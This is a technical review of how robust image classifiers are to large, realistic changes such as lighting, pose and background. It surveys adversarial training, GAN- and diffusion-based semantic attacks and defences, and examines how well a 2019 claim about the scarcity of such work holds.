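# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Large, Realistic Image Changes

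## Large realistic image changes and how robustness to them is defined

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as dog, truck or frog. Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers feed the network many labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree with the labels. A classifier is robust to a change in the picture if its output stays correct after the change. This report considers large, ordinary changes that would not alter the label a person gives, such as dusk falling on a street sign, a car turning to face the camera, or a cow standing on a beach instead of a meadow.

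Most research on robustness has dealt with noise too faint for people to see. The methods and vocabulary for studying large changes grew out of that work, so it comes first.

### Clean accuracy and small pixel changes

A classifier's basic score is its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Researchers often use three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour thumbnails, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

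A model with a score like that can still fail on a picture that somebody has doctored. To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who moves many of these numbers by a few levels, in just the wrong combination, can often change the label while a person sees no difference. Such a change is a pixel-bounded perturbation if its size stays under a fixed limit. Size here means an ℓp norm of the difference between the original image x and the altered image x̂:

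$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-\hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) explains that ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ between two images, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between them, and ℓ∞ is the largest difference at any one place. The customary ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

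There are two standard ways to train against a set of allowed changes. With random augmentation, the training program draws an allowed version of each image at random and trains on that. With adversarial training, it searches for the version that does the most damage to the classifier as it currently stands, trains on that one, and searches afresh at the next step because the classifier has moved. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the second method as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

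$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and 𝒟 for the source of the images. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the δ in 𝒮 that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the θ that minimizes the average of those worst losses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, their training program started from a random point within eight levels of the image and took seven steps of two levels each in a direction that raised the loss, moving the result back inside the limit whenever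 a step went past it.

This works, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, at the same limit of 8/255, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

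### What pixel distance leaves out

Brightening every pixel in a photograph of a dog by 40 levels out of 255 leaves the dog just as easy to recognize, and a passing cloud can change the brightness that much. But 40 levels is five times the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, so even perfect accuracy against perturbations within that limit wouldn't guarantee that a classifier labels the brightened photograph correctly. The mismatch is worse in ℓ2 distance. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by this amount moves it about 8.7 (if no value is clipped at 1), while the customary ℓ2 limit is 0.5.

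Raising the limit does not fix this. Mądry and colleagues noted that an adversary who may change each pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can be right. Realistic changes easily exceed half the scale. Sharif and colleagues measured thumbnails of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both animals were still recognizable, but each thumbnail was at an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.87 from its original, out of a possible 1. A limit high enough to allow these changes would also allow the uniformly grey image.

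Two images can also be close in pixels but look different to people. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in images of digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, to mislead people as well as networks. People named the original digit only 3% of the time. Closeness in pixels is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

The field seems to have relied heavily on pixel norms partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27 of them, each with over a hundred citations. Half of the 27 used the norms because other papers did. A fifth assumed, without evidence, that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. A better reason to use them is that a limit on pixel values is exact and easy to compute, unlike a limit such as "any plausible lighting".

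### Semantic variation, and what counts as large

A semantic variation is a change to an image that a person could describe in words (lighting, colour, pose, background) and that leaves the correct label unchanged. This depends on the task. Changing brown hair to blonde is a semantic variation for a smile detector but not for a hair-colour detector, because it changes the label that the second should give. From here on, a semantic variation is called large if it need not stay close to the original image in pixel distance. Examples include brightening an image by 40 levels and moving a car from a street to a desert.

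The idea predates 2019. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) framed the attacker's task as mapping an image to a natural image that still contains the original object but that the model misclassifies. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter only chosen attributes of a face, and allowed perceptible changes as long as the result looked natural. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, made large changes to colour and texture, fooled an adversarially trained model, and reported that people found the images photorealistic.

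Such images are commonly called "unrestricted adversarial examples", but the usual definition of that term is narrower than that of a large semantic variation. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions: human annotators give the altered image the same label as the original, the model gives it a different one, and people rate it as no more modified-looking than real images, within a small tolerance. The third condition excludes images that keep their label but look modified. This makes sense for an attacker who wants to escape notice, but matters much less to someone who wants a classifier to work at dusk. The condition is also hard to meet. Six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested with 346 participants all failed it. They also argue that earlier user studies, including that of Bhattad and colleagues, offered no statistically significant insights.

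### Average loss and worst-case loss

In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, 𝒮 can be any set. They described richer notions of similarity between images as an important direction for later research. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, a paper from the company DeepMind, replaced the added noise with a set 𝒯 of transformations that should not affect the label. They called the resulting quantity the semantic adversarial risk:

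$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\Big]$$

In words: for each image, apply every allowed transformation t, keep the highest loss that the classifier f incurs, and average those highest losses over all images. Random augmentation aims at a different quantity, in which an average takes the place of the maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\big]$$

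Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average accuracy, and it can be far lower. Suppose a test set has ten photographs, each with ten allowed versions: the original and nine with different lighting. Classifier A gets all ten originals right but misclassifies exactly one relit version of each photograph. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because it makes an error on every photograph. Classifier B gets all ten versions of one photograph wrong and makes no other mistakes, so its average and worst-case accuracy are both 90%.

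Which of the two is better depends on the use. If lighting varies by chance and an occasional error does little harm, A and B are about equal. If someone can choose the lighting, or a single failure would be catastrophic, A is useless. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes an intermediate standard, robustness to most perturbations rather than all, partly because worst-case training can be overly conservative. If errors on one in ten versions of a photograph were allowed, A would pass on every photograph.

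The example also suggests why the two training methods might give different results. If only one lighting in a thousand makes the classifier mislabel a photograph, random augmentation samples that lighting about once in a thousand draws, while adversarial training searches for it each time it uses the photograph.

Real classifiers can closely resemble A. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They tested ordinarily trained classifiers on one random change, on the worst of ten random changes, and on the worst of a grid of 775 combinations (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles).

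| Test set | Unmodified | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

The contrast between random and worst-case changes is sharpest in the MNIST row. A random rotation and shift lowers accuracy by five percentage points, while a thorough grid search for the worst one lowers it by seventy-three. Pixel-bounded adversarial training gave no protection on MNIST, and a classifier trained that way fell to 1.20% accuracy under the grid search.

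The last two columns differ only in how thoroughly the allowed versions of each image were searched. Worst-case accuracy depends on that search, because it is the share of test images for which a stated search finds no misclassified allowed version. A weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Engstrom and colleagues got 79.84% on MNIST when they followed the gradient of the loss, which works well for pixel-bounded perturbations, but 26.02% with the grid. The loss has many local peaks and flat stretches as angle and shift vary, and the gradient search got stuck on them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, notes more generally that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the true worst case for a neural network. With only three settings to vary, a grid gets close to it. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations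 suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only minor further drops with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared random augmentation with worst-case training, using the worst of ten random draws in place of a full search to reduce computation. For the same family of changes, worst-of-ten training had a large advantage on ImageNet and a slight one on MNIST. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised grid accuracy from 31.42% to 32.90%, while worst-of-ten training raised it to 52.76%. On MNIST, random augmentation reached 95.79% and worst-of-ten training reached 97.32%.

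### Generators and latent codes

A short formula can rotate a picture by any angle, but no such formula can put make-up on a face or turn a car around, so researchers use a generator, a learned model that turns a list of numbers or a text into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network trained to tell its images from real ones. The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to rebuild images from compressed descriptions, and a diffusion model forms an image by removing noise step by step. All three are appealing because of what Gowal and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis, which holds that nearly every possible array of pixels is meaningless static and that the images that could plausibly occur, the image manifold, make up a thin part of the whole space. Adding pixel noise tends to push an image off the manifold,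 whereas a good generator produces images on or near it.

A generator makes an image from a list of numbers called the latent code. A small change to the code tends to alter a high-level property of the image, such as its colouring or a feature of a face, whereas a small change to one pixel alters only that pixel. An attacker can therefore search over codes instead of pixels, as Joshi and colleagues did. The same gradient methods apply, because the steps from code to image and from image to loss are both differentiable. But a code may have hundreds of numbers, far too many for a grid search, so any worst-case figure from a search over codes relies on methods like the one that missed most of the failures under rotation.

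A latent code is disentangled if its separate parts control separate properties of the image. Gowal and colleagues split the code into a part z∥ that may bear on the label and a part z⊥ that does not. Formally, once z∥ is known, z⊥ carries no further information about the label y:

$$\mathbb{P}(y\mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = \mathbb{P}(y\mid z_\parallel)$$

The allowed versions of an image are all the images that the generator makes from the same z∥ and any permitted z⊥. They used StyleGAN, a GAN in which the coarse part of the code controls features such as the pose of a face and the fine part mainly controls the colour scheme. They assumed that the fine part was irrelevant to the label, but they concede that a perfect split between relevant and irrelevant parts is rarely available because people do not always know which variations should affect a label.

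Real photographs come without a latent code, so inversion is used to find one from which the generator reproduces a given photograph. Gowal and colleagues began with an average code, generated an image from it, and compared that image with the photograph, both pixel by pixel and through the internal activations of VGG-16, an existing classifier. They then repeatedly adjusted the code to reduce the difference. Several codes can yield the same image, so they added a penalty that steered the search towards codes whose fine part they could swap without spoiling the image. The reconstruction is only approximate, which may contribute to a classifier's failure on the altered image.

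### The statement of 2019

Gowal and colleagues combined these pieces in a training method, AdvMix, and reviewed earlier work to show why it was needed. They noted that others had studied rotations and had used generators to produce misleading images. The one study they named on robustness to semantic variations had kept each altered image close to its original. They wrote in December 2019 that there had otherwise been "little to no work demonstrating robustness to large semantically plausible variations", and that the effect of training for such robustness was therefore unclear.

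That sentence raises two questions, the first being whether it was true. An attack that fools a classifier with a recoloured photograph demonstrates fragility, so papers like those of Joshi and Bhattad do not contradict it. A counterexample would have to show a classifier remaining robust to semantic variations that need not be close to the original image in pixel distance. The rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues come close, since small rotations produce large pixel distances, but a rotation is a modest change compared with a new background or viewpoint.

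The other question is how training against large variations affects a classifier. It might raise worst-case accuracy only on the changes and the search used in training, or it might also help against stronger searches and changes not used in training. Clean accuracy could rise or fall. Training might also affect accuracy under natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test photographs that comes from how people collected them rather than from deliberate modification. Most users of a classifier will encounter this kind of shift.

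## What had been tested by 2019 and why so few studies covered large changes

To support their statement, Gowal and colleagues cited four studies that used learned networks to make misleading images, and a fifth that also trained a classifier to resist them. Whether these studies support it depends on what each one changed in the image, how large the change could be, and whether anyone trained a classifier to resist that change.

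### The four attack studies

The earliest came from Google. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) trained one network to alter images so as to make another misclassify them. Training penalized the ℓ2 distance between the altered image and the original, as well as any failure to produce a chosen wrong label. The change had no fixed limit, and only the weight on the distance penalty restrained it. On MNIST, cutting that weight to a tenth of its value raised the success rate of one design from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits became harder to recognize.

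A few orange dots on a photographed dog's face led an ImageNet classifier to output "volcano", and darker lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle led it to output "zebra". These changes are more like graffiti than new lighting or a new pose. Baluja and Fischer outlined how to use such images in adversarial training, with a cap on their distance from the original, but did not try it. More than two years later, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still listed a contest between a classifier and such a network as a direction for future research.

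*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, an attack that limits how much each pixel can change. Its generator produces a pattern to add to a real image, and a second network pushes the result to look real. The limit per pixel was eight levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.01 on larger, ImageNet-type photographs. People who saw each of those photographs beside its altered version picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

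Gowal and colleagues misdescribe the AdvGAN study by Xiao and colleagues. They write that it used an AC-GAN, a generator that takes a class label as an extra input, and they group it with work on semantically relevant changes to digits and faces. AdvGAN's generator takes an image instead of a class label, and the experiments included no faces. Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on classifiers with existing kinds of adversarial training but trained none on AdvGAN's own images, although they called AdvGAN a promising candidate for that use. There was therefore less earlier work on large variations than Gowal and colleagues suggested.

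In 2018, Song, Shu and colleagues dropped the limit on pixel changes in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They used an AC-GAN to generate each image from scratch, so there was no original from which to measure a distance. They picked a class, such as the digit 3, and searched the generator's latent codes for an image of that class that the classifier would get wrong. The search stayed near a random starting code to keep the results varied, and a helper classifier inside the AC-GAN had to keep recognizing the intended class. Five crowd workers then labelled each image, and the attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended class.

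The new attack succeeded against adversarially trained classifiers 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on faces sorted by gender. Pixel-bounded attacks on the same three classifiers succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the new attack had to produce a specific wrong label and the pixel-bounded attacks could produce any. The new attack's task was harder, so the classifiers' protection against pixel noise evidently did little to stop it. Song and colleagues hoped that others would build defences, but did not train any on images from the attack.

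Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, edited chosen attributes of existing faces and street scenes, again without an ℓp limit. They report that existing defences designed for pixel changes and for attribute changes both failed against these edits.

| Study | What changed | Limit on the change | Training against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer | Whatever a learned network altered | Penalty on ℓ2 distance, no fixed limit | Outlined, not tried |
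| Xiao and colleagues | A learned pattern added to the image | Fixed pixel limit | None on its own images |
| Song and colleagues | The whole image, made from scratch | No pixel limit | None on its own images |
| Qiu and colleagues | Attributes of faces and street scenes | No ℓp limit | Existing defences failed |

Two of the four studies clearly involved large semantic variations, and neither reported a classifier that withstood them.

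### The Robust Manifold Defense

The study that Gowal and colleagues singled out as an exception, *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019; first posted in 2017), did train a classifier. It started from a weakness in an earlier defense, Defense-GAN, which replaces each incoming image with the closest image its generator can make and classifies the replacement. This is supposed to remove adversarial noise.

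Jalal and colleagues asked how badly such a scheme could go wrong. Suppose that a real image x lies within a distance η of some generated image G(z), where z is a latent code. An attacker moves x by at most ε, to x′, which lies within η of another generated image G(z′). By the triangle inequality,

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \|G(z)-x\|+\|x-x'\|+\|x'-G(z')\| \le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

So if the attack succeeds, there must be two latent codes whose images are within 2η + ε of each other but receive different outputs from the classifier C. The attacker can look for such pairs directly:

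$$\max_{z,z'} L\big(C(G(z)),\,C(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|\le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here L measures the difference between the classifier's two outputs. The search needs no photograph or label. Jalal and colleagues call it the "overpowered attack" because the attacker chooses both images. A version tied to real test digits cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack.

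They then trained on the pairs, starting on MNIST with a classifier already trained with ordinary adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. In each round they found 50 pairs, took one small training step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together, and ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. After about ten rounds, accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack of size 1.5 reached 96.26%. The best earlier method, TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), scored 91.88%.

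That is a gain in resistance to small pixel changes, because the test altered real digits within a pixel limit. The test did not cover semantic variations. When the attack size rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the new classifier's accuracy fell only to 95.21%, while that of TRADES fell to 69.59%. The new method may be that much better, but such a small drop can also mean that the gradient search is getting stuck. The comparison included no other kind of attack to check this.

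The method also required balancing generated pairs against ordinary training. With too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to artefacts, which are flaws in the generator's images, and end up guessing at random on the actual digits. Anyone who trains a classifier on generated images runs the same risk. Jalal and colleagues tried three, five and eight passes of ordinary training between batches of pairs, and five worked best.

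The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs, and a classifier that sorts faces by gender. Before the new training, 93% of the pairs the search produced were close enough to count, and 57% of those received different labels. Afterwards, all the pairs were close enough, and 22% received different labels.

These percentages measure more than the classifier's mistakes. A smooth path through the latent codes can lead from a man's face to a woman's, and any classifier that tells the two apart must switch labels somewhere along it. Two nearly identical images on either side of the switch will get different labels, however good the classifier is. Jalal and colleagues noticed that their pairs tended to combine features of both classes, which fits this explanation. Training also made the switch more gradual. The average divergence between the classifier's outputs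 on a pair fell from 2.47 to 0.08, where zero means the outputs are identical.

The closeness limit kept the study from testing large changes. On CelebA it allowed an average squared difference of about 2·10⁻⁴ per colour value. If those values ran from 0 to 1, a typical one could move by about 3.6 levels out of 255. On that scale, brightening a face by 40 levels gives a squared difference of about 0.025, more than a hundred times the limit. The search still found changes in facial hair and slightly wider eyes, which Jalal and colleagues called "meaningful (though minute)", but it could not replace a background or turn a head.

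They also could not have raised the limit far. The search has no labels, so the only reason to think that both images should have the same label is that they are close. With a loose enough limit, the search could return a clear picture of a man and a clear picture of a woman, and the training would penalize the classifier for telling them apart. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by holding constant the part of the latent code that may be relevant to the label, which left the pixels free to change.

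### Studies that the review left out

Gowal and colleagues did not mention several other studies, some of which would have supported their argument. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* converted CIFAR-10 images to hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness), then randomly shifted the hue and saturation but not the value. A green frog might turn purple but keep its shading. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, fell to 5.7% on these images. Fazlija and colleagues call this method the first colour-based unrestricted attack.

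Joshi and colleagues allowed even larger changes in their attacks on face images. They used generators with a separate control for each attribute and searched over the control settings. A gender classifier's accuracy fell from 99.7% on clean images to 52% when the search could alter only eyeglasses, to 14% with only the shape of the nose, and to 1% with age, chubbiness and paleness together. The largest change to any pixel value was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range.

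Joshi and colleagues also tried the worst of ten random settings. For age, chubbiness and paleness, this left accuracy at 81%, compared with 1% for the gradient search. The gap gives a reason to expect adversarial training on such changes to differ from random augmentation. But with another generator and five attributes, the random settings were more damaging, cutting accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 70.4% for the gradient search. They studied attacks and did not present a classifier trained to withstand them.

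Other attacks had used computer rendering to change the lighting or shape of objects, but Joshi and colleagues point out that these attacks require precise 3D models.

Work on defences challenges the claim more strongly. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. In response, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (January 2019, eleven months before the claim) describes a classifier trained with a version of TRADES for a contest whose allowed changes included rotations, translations, resizing and more than 17 common corruptions. Gowal and colleagues cite this paper only for its work on pixel norms. The listed changes can be large in pixel distance, but they mostly move or degrade a picture, whereas a new pose or hairstyle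 changes what it shows.

Stutz and colleagues came closer still in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), where they trained classifiers on misleading images that lie on an approximate image manifold. They were studying how adversarial robustness relates to accuracy on ordinary images, and they reported that this training raised that accuracy.

Elsewhere, the review by Gowal and colleagues describes a partial counterexample: two attempts to train classifiers against large changes. These methods use photographs grouped by the conditions in which they were taken, or several photographs of the same object, to teach a classifier which differences to ignore. Both made classifiers less sensitive to misleading correlations, but neither searches for the worst version of an image, and both need somebody to collect and annotate the groups.

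Other researchers also considered the area little explored. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), posted a month before the claim, called research on unrestricted examples "relatively under-explored", and Joshi and colleagues described their own setting similarly. This agreement is only modest evidence, because people who present a new method have a reason to stress the gap it fills.

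### Why large changes received so little attention

Habit partly explains why so few studies covered large changes. The survey of 32 papers described earlier found that many researchers used pixel norms because others had. Pixel norms also made results comparable. Xiao and colleagues kept AdvGAN within fixed pixel limits so that the comparison with other attacks would be fair. Jalal and colleagues searched over generated images but still reported their MNIST results on real test digits, which they noted made the results directly comparable with earlier ones. A researcher who measured accuracy under "plausible changes of lighting" would have had no earlier results to compare with. Baluja and Fischer wrote that a distance matching human perception would be ideal, but they used ℓ2 because it was simpler.

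Pixel limits also spared earlier researchers from checking labels because, as Song and colleagues explain, they could assume that a slightly altered picture of a dog still showed a dog. Without the limits, somebody has to check. In one MNIST experiment, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each of two classifiers and asked five workers about each image, which required 50,000 judgements per classifier. They tested digits and gender because workers would find those labels easier and less ambiguous than the CIFAR-10 categories. Brown and colleagues went further and discarded every photograph on which their labellers did not all agree.

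People can check a test set in this way, but not the images used in adversarial training, because the training program makes new ones at every step. One pass over MNIST's 60,000 training digits, with one new image per digit and five workers per image, would require 300,000 judgements. Anyone training against large changes therefore has to trust that the generator preserves the label.

Until about 2019, researchers had little reason to trust generators in this way. Even with small handwritten digits, when Song and colleagues showed workers a generated image beside a real one, the workers picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time in one test and 78.2% in another, where guessing would give 50%. On faces, Joshi and colleagues found it hard to change one attribute without disturbing others, and some of their edits left severe artefacts. Jalal and colleagues said the main limitation of their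 method was that it needed a good generator. StyleGAN, the generator used in AdvMix, appeared at a major conference in 2019, so Gowal and colleagues had a tool that was not available for the 2017 and 2018 studies.

Finally, researchers who built attacks rarely went on to train defences, perhaps partly because of the computation required. Joshi and colleagues ran their search on 500 test images, whereas adversarial training repeats the search for every batch of training images. Jalal and colleagues used 500 search steps per batch on CelebA, compared with the seven that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

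The computation required does not explain every case, however. Baluja and Fischer, and Xiao and colleagues, designed their networks to be fast, and Xiao's AdvGAN could produce a thousand altered images in under a hundredth of a second. Both groups suggested using their networks for adversarial training but left that to others, perhaps because a successful attack was enough for a paper.

### The same claim in 2021

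The statement was still being repeated after the situation had changed. *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) presents NaTra, a training method that edits images through their latent codes. Its review of earlier work repeats the passage by Gowal and colleagues almost word for word, including the same attack studies, the same mistake about AdvGAN and the same single exception. The paper then describes itself as "the first to analyze the difference between adversarial training and data augmentation" for semantically meaningful variations.

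By then this was no longer true. AdvMix had appeared more than a year earlier, and Gowal and colleagues had compared it with random augmentation on the same kind of change. Wang and colleagues knew of that work, since they cite it and list AdvMix among the methods for comparison. Their passage copies the 2019 statement, so it isn't evidence that the gap was still open in 2021.

### How far the claim held

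The claim was essentially right for large changes made with a generator. Researchers had shown many times that new colours, altered faces and images made from scratch could fool a classifier. Jalal and colleagues trained against generated images but kept the two images in each pair almost identical. Stutz and colleagues came closest to a counterexample, but the main benefit they reported from such training was higher accuracy on ordinary images.

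The claim is too strong if it also covers changes that can be made without a generator. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues had already compared random augmentation and worst-of-ten training as defenses against rotations and shifts. Gowal and colleagues cite that paper but claim to be the first to analyze this difference, which is true only if a rotation does not count as a semantically meaningful variation. The bird-or-bicycle classifier and the methods based on grouped photographs are also partial exceptions, though the phrase "little to no work" leaves some room for them.

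Their claim that the effect of training was unclear had better support. Existing studies covered rotations, common corruptions, tiny differences between generated faces, and accuracy on ordinary images. None reported how often a classifier withstood a search over large changes of colour, pose or background both before and after it was trained against them.

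## How a set of allowed changes is built and how the correct label can be lost

In the formula of Gowal and colleagues, the set 𝒯 determines which versions of an image are searched for the worst case. Ideally, 𝒯 would produce every realistic version of the image that keeps its label, and nothing else. Nobody can list all those versions, so every method replaces them with something a computer can search.

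### Six ways to build the set

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written transformations | A formula and a range, such as −30 to 30 degrees | Rotated, shifted or recoloured copies | Few realistic changes have a formula, and too wide a range can change the label |
| Edits of named attributes | Photographs with labelled attributes, such as eyeglasses | The same picture with chosen attributes altered | Only labelled attributes can vary, and editing one can disturb others |
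| Parts of a GAN's latent code | Photographs, and a decision about which part of the code may vary | Images that share the rest of the code | It is hard to know what each part controls |
| Variation models | Pairs of photographs, before and after a change | New versions of a given photograph | Every kind of change needs its own pairs |
| 3D rendering | A 3D model, with camera and lighting settings | The object from any angle, in any light | Every class needs 3D models, and some conditions are hard to render |
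| Text instructions | A sentence and a diffusion model | Images that roughly fit the sentence | The words leave much open, and the generator may not follow them |

Transformations specified by hand are the easiest to inspect, but a badly chosen range can still make the original label wrong. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues made images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, varying their position, slant and size and rotating them by up to 90 degrees in either direction. A quarter turn makes an H look like an I with serifs, and both letters were in the set.

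Formulas also ignore what a picture shows. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, call such changes context-insensitive. For example, a formula can tint a whole photograph but cannot repaint only the car. With a 3D model, a program can rotate the car, but Dunn and colleagues consider writing the necessary renderer far too expensive in most domains. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, add that snow is very hard to render. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, reduce the need for ready-made 3D models by using a diffusion model to build an object from text and then rendering it from different camera positions. The quality of the object then depends on the diffusion model.

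A GAN needs no pairs, attribute labels or 3D models. It learns from the variation in its training photographs, though Dunn and colleagues warn that GANs tend to miss some kinds of variation altogether. Its main weakness is that nobody chose what the parts of the code would mean. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, object that it is not obvious what the set used by Gowal and colleagues will capture.

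Wong and Kolter learn the change itself from examples. For lighting, they used photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lightings. They trained a conditional VAE g, which takes a photograph x and a short code z and outputs a changed version of x. The allowed set is

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here ε limits how unusual the change is, whereas in a pixel limit it restricts how many levels a pixel moves. ε can also be chosen from data. For blur, fog and similar corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, the limits were 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes of real examples.

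They propose two tests of such a set. The necessary-subset test checks whether the set built from one photograph in a real pair contains a close match to the other. In this test, the average error for lighting was 0.006. If that is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical colour value is off by about 20 levels out of 255. The sufficient-likelihood test checks whether random draws from the set are reasonably likely to produce the real change.

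Both tests check that the set contains real changes, but neither rules out members that don't belong. A set containing every possible image would pass the necessary-subset test. It would do badly on the likelihood test, but that test averages over random draws, so it can miss the rare members that an adversarial search looks for.

Text instructions cover the widest range of changes with the least work. Dünkel and colleagues trained small add-ons to a diffusion model that push its images from "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". A multiplier called the scale sets how strongly the add-on acts, so the amount of snow can increase gradually. Hu and colleagues name three weaknesses of text as a specification: many different images fit the same sentence, a sentence leaves out details of the setting, and the boundary of what still fits is unclear. For example, "a car in snow" could have a dusting of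 snow on its roof or be buried up to the windows.

Hu and colleagues observe that when the search runs through the diffusion model, it can be hard to tell whether it has caused the classifier to mislabel the image or the generator to stray from the instruction. If the generator has strayed, the classifier may be right about what the image now shows.

### Why a large change can lose the label

Without a small limit on pixel changes, nothing guarantees that an altered image keeps its label. For example, a search through latent codes can move smoothly from an image of a 5 to an image of a 6.

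Stutz and colleagues therefore put the label into their definition of an attack. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of the original image, and p the true probabilities of the labels given an image. An altered image x̃ on the image manifold is a valid adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every } y'\neq y$$

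The classifier must get the image wrong, and the original label must still be the most probable one. If the search has turned a 5 into an image that is more likely a 6, a classifier that outputs "6" has made no mistake.

Nobody knows p, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, a cross between a VAE and a GAN. An attack on an image of a 5 could use only the generator trained on 5s. It could change each number in the generator's input code by at most 0.3 and had to keep each one between −2 and 2. The attacks found meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

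This makes lost labels less likely but does not rule them out. A generator trained on 5s makes images that are plausible as 5s, but the definition requires images that are more plausible as 5s than as anything else. A sloppy digit can be plausible as both a 5 and a 6. The generators were also approximations. Stutz and colleagues show an irregular A that does not strictly belong to the image manifold, and they say that the quality of their generators clearly limited the results on faces. Using the same remedy on ImageNet would require a thousand generators, one for each class.

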